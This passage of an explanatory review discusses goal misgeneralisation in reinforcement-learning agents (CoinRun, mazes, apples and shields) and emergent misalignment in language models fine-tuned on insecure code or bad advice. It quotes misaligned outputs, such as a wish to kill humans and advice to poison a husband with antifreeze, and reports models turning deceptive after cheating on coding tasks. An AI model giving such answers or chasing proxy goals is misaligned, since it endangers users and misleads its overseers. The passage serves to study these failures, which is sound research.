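The first sum runs over possible goals $R$, and the second over "devices" $d$, which are fixed tables of reactions to what is in front of the system. The weights $\eta$ give the prior probability of each goal and device. A system has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{device}}$. On simulated routes through a grid, the method gave a probability above 0.999 that a route leading straight to the goal's old position was goal-directed. For a route that wandered at random after a change of starting point, the probability was 0.07. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

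### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

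An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the share of coins collected can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive, since it ran past coins it could have taken.

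Getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in every training level, so the training data gave no basis for preferring either goal, as with the odd numbers in Marcus's identity task. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a substitute goal when it is simpler to compute than the intended one, or when it gives the agent feedback more often. In another of their games, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour affected their choice more than shape did.

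Two parts of the same system can even generalise differently. The CoinRun agent had one output that chose its moves and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was high near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there.

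These results support the sceptic's second premise, since the bias of the method determined what the agent did once the coin had moved. They are less favourable to the idea that nothing useful carries over. Levels with the coin elsewhere were outside the support of the training distribution, and the agent's ability to jump and dodge survived the change. (The obstacles were of the same kind as before, so this was not a hard test of skill.)

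### A few levels that break the tie

Langosco and colleagues also found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when its position varied in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and that more variation helped further. The kind of variation matters too. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, they varied the cheese's position within a region near that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, presumably because heading there still usually worked.

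An agent can learn an unintended goal even when its training data distinguishes that goal from the intended one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and let it pick up shields for protection. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Only apples had earned it rewards in training, so the data did distinguish the two goals, but an agent that overvalued shields lost very little reward in a short game.

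*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets there. Suppose that one CoinRun level in a thousand has its coin in an unusual place. An agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of the average reward, so training that stops just short of the maximum could still produce it. But its largest regret is the full reward for a coin, no matter how rare the unusual levels are. In grid-world experiments, existing methods based on regret were more robust than training on ordinary random levels, although they didn't always find the solution the theorem describes. The approach also needs a level generator that can produce the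 unusual cases, so its designer must anticipate them.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues found a stranger case, which they named emergent misalignment, in language models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

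The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. Asked for its wish, it answered with a wish to kill humans who were dangerous to it. It suggested that someone who was tired of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Its answers were clearly misaligned 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. The fine-tuned model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so it hadn't simply lost its training to refuse dangerous requests.

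In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained on the same vulnerable code but changed the requests to ask for it as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that this largely eliminated the broad misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that training on secure code didn't cause it either. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the original result, and the apparent purpose of the answers seems to matter too.

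The effect has since appeared with many other kinds of data. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it with code and with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of prompts on other subjects, respectively. Nadaf warns that such rates depend strongly on the questions asked, so they can't be compared between studies.

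Training on more realistic data had weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Mixing in good data also reduced misalignment. With code, mild misalignment appeared when 75 per cent of the examples were bad, while with health advice 25 per cent was enough.

### Characters learned in pretraining

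Emergent misalignment contradicts the sceptic's first premise if "near" means "on the same subject", because training on insecure code changed answers about marriage. The tangent kernel helps explain this, since inputs on different subjects can have similar gradients. It doesn't explain why the gradients for insecure code and murderous advice are so similar.

Wang and colleagues propose that the link comes from pretraining. Web text contains many kinds of speaker, and a model that predicts it well has to learn what each kind tends to say. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more probable, including features associated with malicious or sarcastic characters. Since these features also affect the model's answers on other subjects, those answers change too.

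To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. One of these responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the activity of the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activity of the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent by strengthening a single feature.

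Nadaf found a related structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model identical answers to read, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the directions in which its activity differed. Removing random directions throughout fine-tuning had no effect, but removing the ones he had recorded lowered misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. This also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the broad behaviour can be separated from the narrow one.

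The same study weakens the case for the security-course control. Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the educational version, so the original difference was absent and may even have reversed. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code wasn't educational, but a step on harmless chat pushed it harder than either. The control is the best evidence that apparent purpose matters, but its result may not hold for smaller models.

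It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment with 35 training steps on either secure code or correct health advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also saw a misaligned model recover within about 40 good examples and then seem to resist being misaligned again. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the phenomenon is real but brittle.

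### Distance from the fine-tuning data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether misalignment fades with distance from the fine-tuning examples. They measured the distance of a prompt $x$ in the model as it was before fine-tuning:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activity the prompt produces in a middle layer, and $\mu$ is the average activity over the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers to 822 chatbot prompts for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was $-0.73$, where $-1$ would mean harmfulness always fell as distance grew. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activity before fine-tuning predicts how a model will answer particular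 questions afterwards.

This learned distance is close to what the sceptic needs, because researchers can compute it before they see the results. It supports a weaker version of the first premise, in which the influence of training examples fades with distance instead of stopping at the edge of their subject. But the correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the scores, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the scatter, and reported the layer that gave the best result. Distance also failed to predict the effects of small changes of wording. Adding a few random symbols to a question could change the harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100.

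They also dispute that the model adopts a generally evil character. If it did, they reason, fine-tuning should have the same pattern of effects as an instruction to act evil. The table gives the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure code for four models.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to act evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 |
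| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the averages, $-0.745$ and $-0.082$. But the values behind the second average vary widely, and in Olmo the instruction produced as strong a pattern as fine-tuning did. Their evidence against a single "misalignment direction" shared by all such models is stronger. They took the direction found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, and the second model's misalignment rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Several characters, or several features that combine differently for each data set, would still fit both this result and the experiments at OpenAI.

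If the link between bad code and bad advice comes from pretraining, emergent misalignment is a weaker example of generalisation beyond the training data than it first appears, because fine-tuning would be selecting behaviour the model had already learned from other text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates the features responsible, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A more direct test would remove such text, pretrain the model again and repeat the fine-tuning, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without drawings.
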